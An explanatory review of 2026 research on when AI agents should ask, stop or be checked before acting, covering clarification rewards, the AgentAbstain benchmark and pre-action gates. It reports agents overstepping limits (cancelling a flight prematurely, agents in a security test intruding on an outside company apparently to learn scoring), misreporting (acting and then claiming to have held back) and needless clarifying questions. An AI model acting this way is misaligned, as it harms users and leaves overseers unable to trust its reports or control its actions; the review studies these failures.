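Telling a model to ask clarifying questions can lower its score. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists two years. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct one. A small model scored 0.312 when it always answered directly and 0.177 when it always asked first. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked about 41% of the clear requests and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

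The CIGAsk training method adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first measures how useful a question was, and is proportional to how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a fixed copy of the model. The second is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for answering one without asking, −0.3 for asking about a clear request, and zero for answering a clear request directly.

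After training, the model scored 0.795. It asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. If about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to watch a customer-service agent and ask the user a question when the agent's tool calls suggested that something was missing. The reward was the increase in the model's log-probability for the user's true goal. In training, a simulated user gave information only in reply to specific questions, so that the model could not earn rewards for vague ones.

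In one comparison, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks without the extra model. An untrained version of that model asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 14.9%, while the trained version asked 1.3 and raised it to 17.8%. Across five agents, training raised success by an average of 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task. The gain is small, and most tasks still failed.

Neither method learns how much a question burdens a particular user or how much damage a wrong action would do. Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize asking, so any question that reveals something about the goal is worth asking, as with curiosity rewards that measure information gain. CIGAsk penalizes an unnecessary question equally whether the task is trivial or serious.

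### How often agents act when they should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they should not act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, and the tasks in each pair differ in only one detail. In one task, the agent should do what the user asked. In the other, the changed detail makes the act wrong, harmful or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%.

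In one case, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, which left the user without a flight, although reading all the instructions first would have taken almost no effort.

The table shows ten of the models. The last column counts only the pairs in which the model completed the task it should have done, so it measures restraint separately from skill.

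| Model | Both tasks correct | Stopped when it should, among tasks it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

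On average, the 17 models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should stop. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting. Being good at a task did not make a model better at recognising when to stop. Models stopped no more often on tasks that would change something, such as by deleting a file, than on tasks that only required a report. By the calculation above, they should be more careful with changes, especially permanent ones.

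In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on, so gathering more information would not have helped. In 2.6% of all the cases where it should have stopped, the agent went ahead and then told the user that it had held back.

These rates do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. The agent should stop in half of the tasks, which is probably a far larger share than in real work, and language models wrote the tasks. But three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed, and the gap between acting and stopping appears in nearly every model.

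### Checks that run before every act

An overconfident model will not see a reason to ask, so some developers add checks that run whatever the model's confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents*, tested such a check on shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. It has three parts:

- whether the command follows the shell's grammar
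- whether the program it names is installed
- whether each option it uses appears in the program's help text

On 9,930 commands, the full check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and raised a false alarm on 10.0% of the valid ones, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. Checking only the grammar and the program's name caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from genuine options that the software failed to find in the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous style of option lowered false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors, but the test contained no invalid options in that style.

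Four out of five commands in the test were invalid. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the check would catch about 19 of them but raise 98 false alarms, so five out of six alarms would be wrong. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when its syntax is wrong or its program is missing, and warning about doubtful options.

The check cannot detect whether a valid command is the one the user wanted. A command that deletes the wrong folder passes if its grammar, program and options are correct. Without the check, many invalid commands would have failed with an error message and done no harm.

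The benefit is clearer for edits to program files, where a mistake can go unnoticed. If an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 after someone has added a line above them, it overwrites the wrong lines and gets no error. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted the file 99.1% of the time after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never went to the wrong place when the software rejected any quote without an exact, unique match. After a rejection, the agent can read the file again and retry.

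Checking an act against a policy requires some judgment about the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a gate that checks an agent's proposed act, such as changing a booking or handing a customer over to a human, before the agent carries it out. A language model turns the company's policy into program code and yes-or-no questions in advance. The code checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts. A separate model answers the questions, such as whether the customer asked for the change, and gives a probability for each answer. If the gate finds a problem, it sends the proposal back with an explanation so that the agent can revise it.

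The researchers compared agents with and without the gate:

- **Telephone support:** All eight agents improved. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 39.5% to 80.7%. The gate's most distinctive check here was for agents that gave up before trying every required step.
- **Airline bookings:** Four of six agents solved more tasks in all three attempts and two solved fewer. The researchers had switched off the check on handing customers over, because in earlier tests it flagged 26% of the handovers in conversations that the agent otherwise handled correctly.
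- **General tool use:** All nine agents solved more tasks in all three attempts, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but five of them solved fewer tasks in at least one attempt.

The gate also gives the agent extra chances to revise, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the checks. After one or two revisions, depending on the check, the gate lets the next proposal through without examining it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it is a weakness if the action cannot be undone.

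### Calculated questions compared with fixed checks

An agent that decides whether to ask by calculating the value of the answer accounts for the stakes and the user's time, but each decision requires several model calls. The calculation misses mistakes the model is confident about and any user aims the model did not think of. It also counts only the harms included in the agent's utility. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test intruded on Hugging Face, an outside company. The AI evaluator METR reported in August that they seemed to have done so chiefly to learn how the test was scored. That information is valuable to an agent whose utility depends only on its score, so calculating its value would not have stopped them.

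A fixed check still works when the agent has the wrong goal, as long as the agent cannot bypass it. It takes little effort if a program runs it and more if a person has to approve each action. It misses harmful actions that meet its conditions and interrupts some harmless ones. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of the authorised tasks remained usable. Disrupting up to a quarter of legitimate tasks is too much for routine work but may be acceptable for large payments.

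A fixed rule for when to ask is safer for permanent deletions, payments and messages to strangers, because an overconfident agent may calculate that it does not need to ask. For drafts, searches and other acts that the user can easily correct, calculating whether to ask wastes less of the user's time, and the agent should often go ahead without asking.
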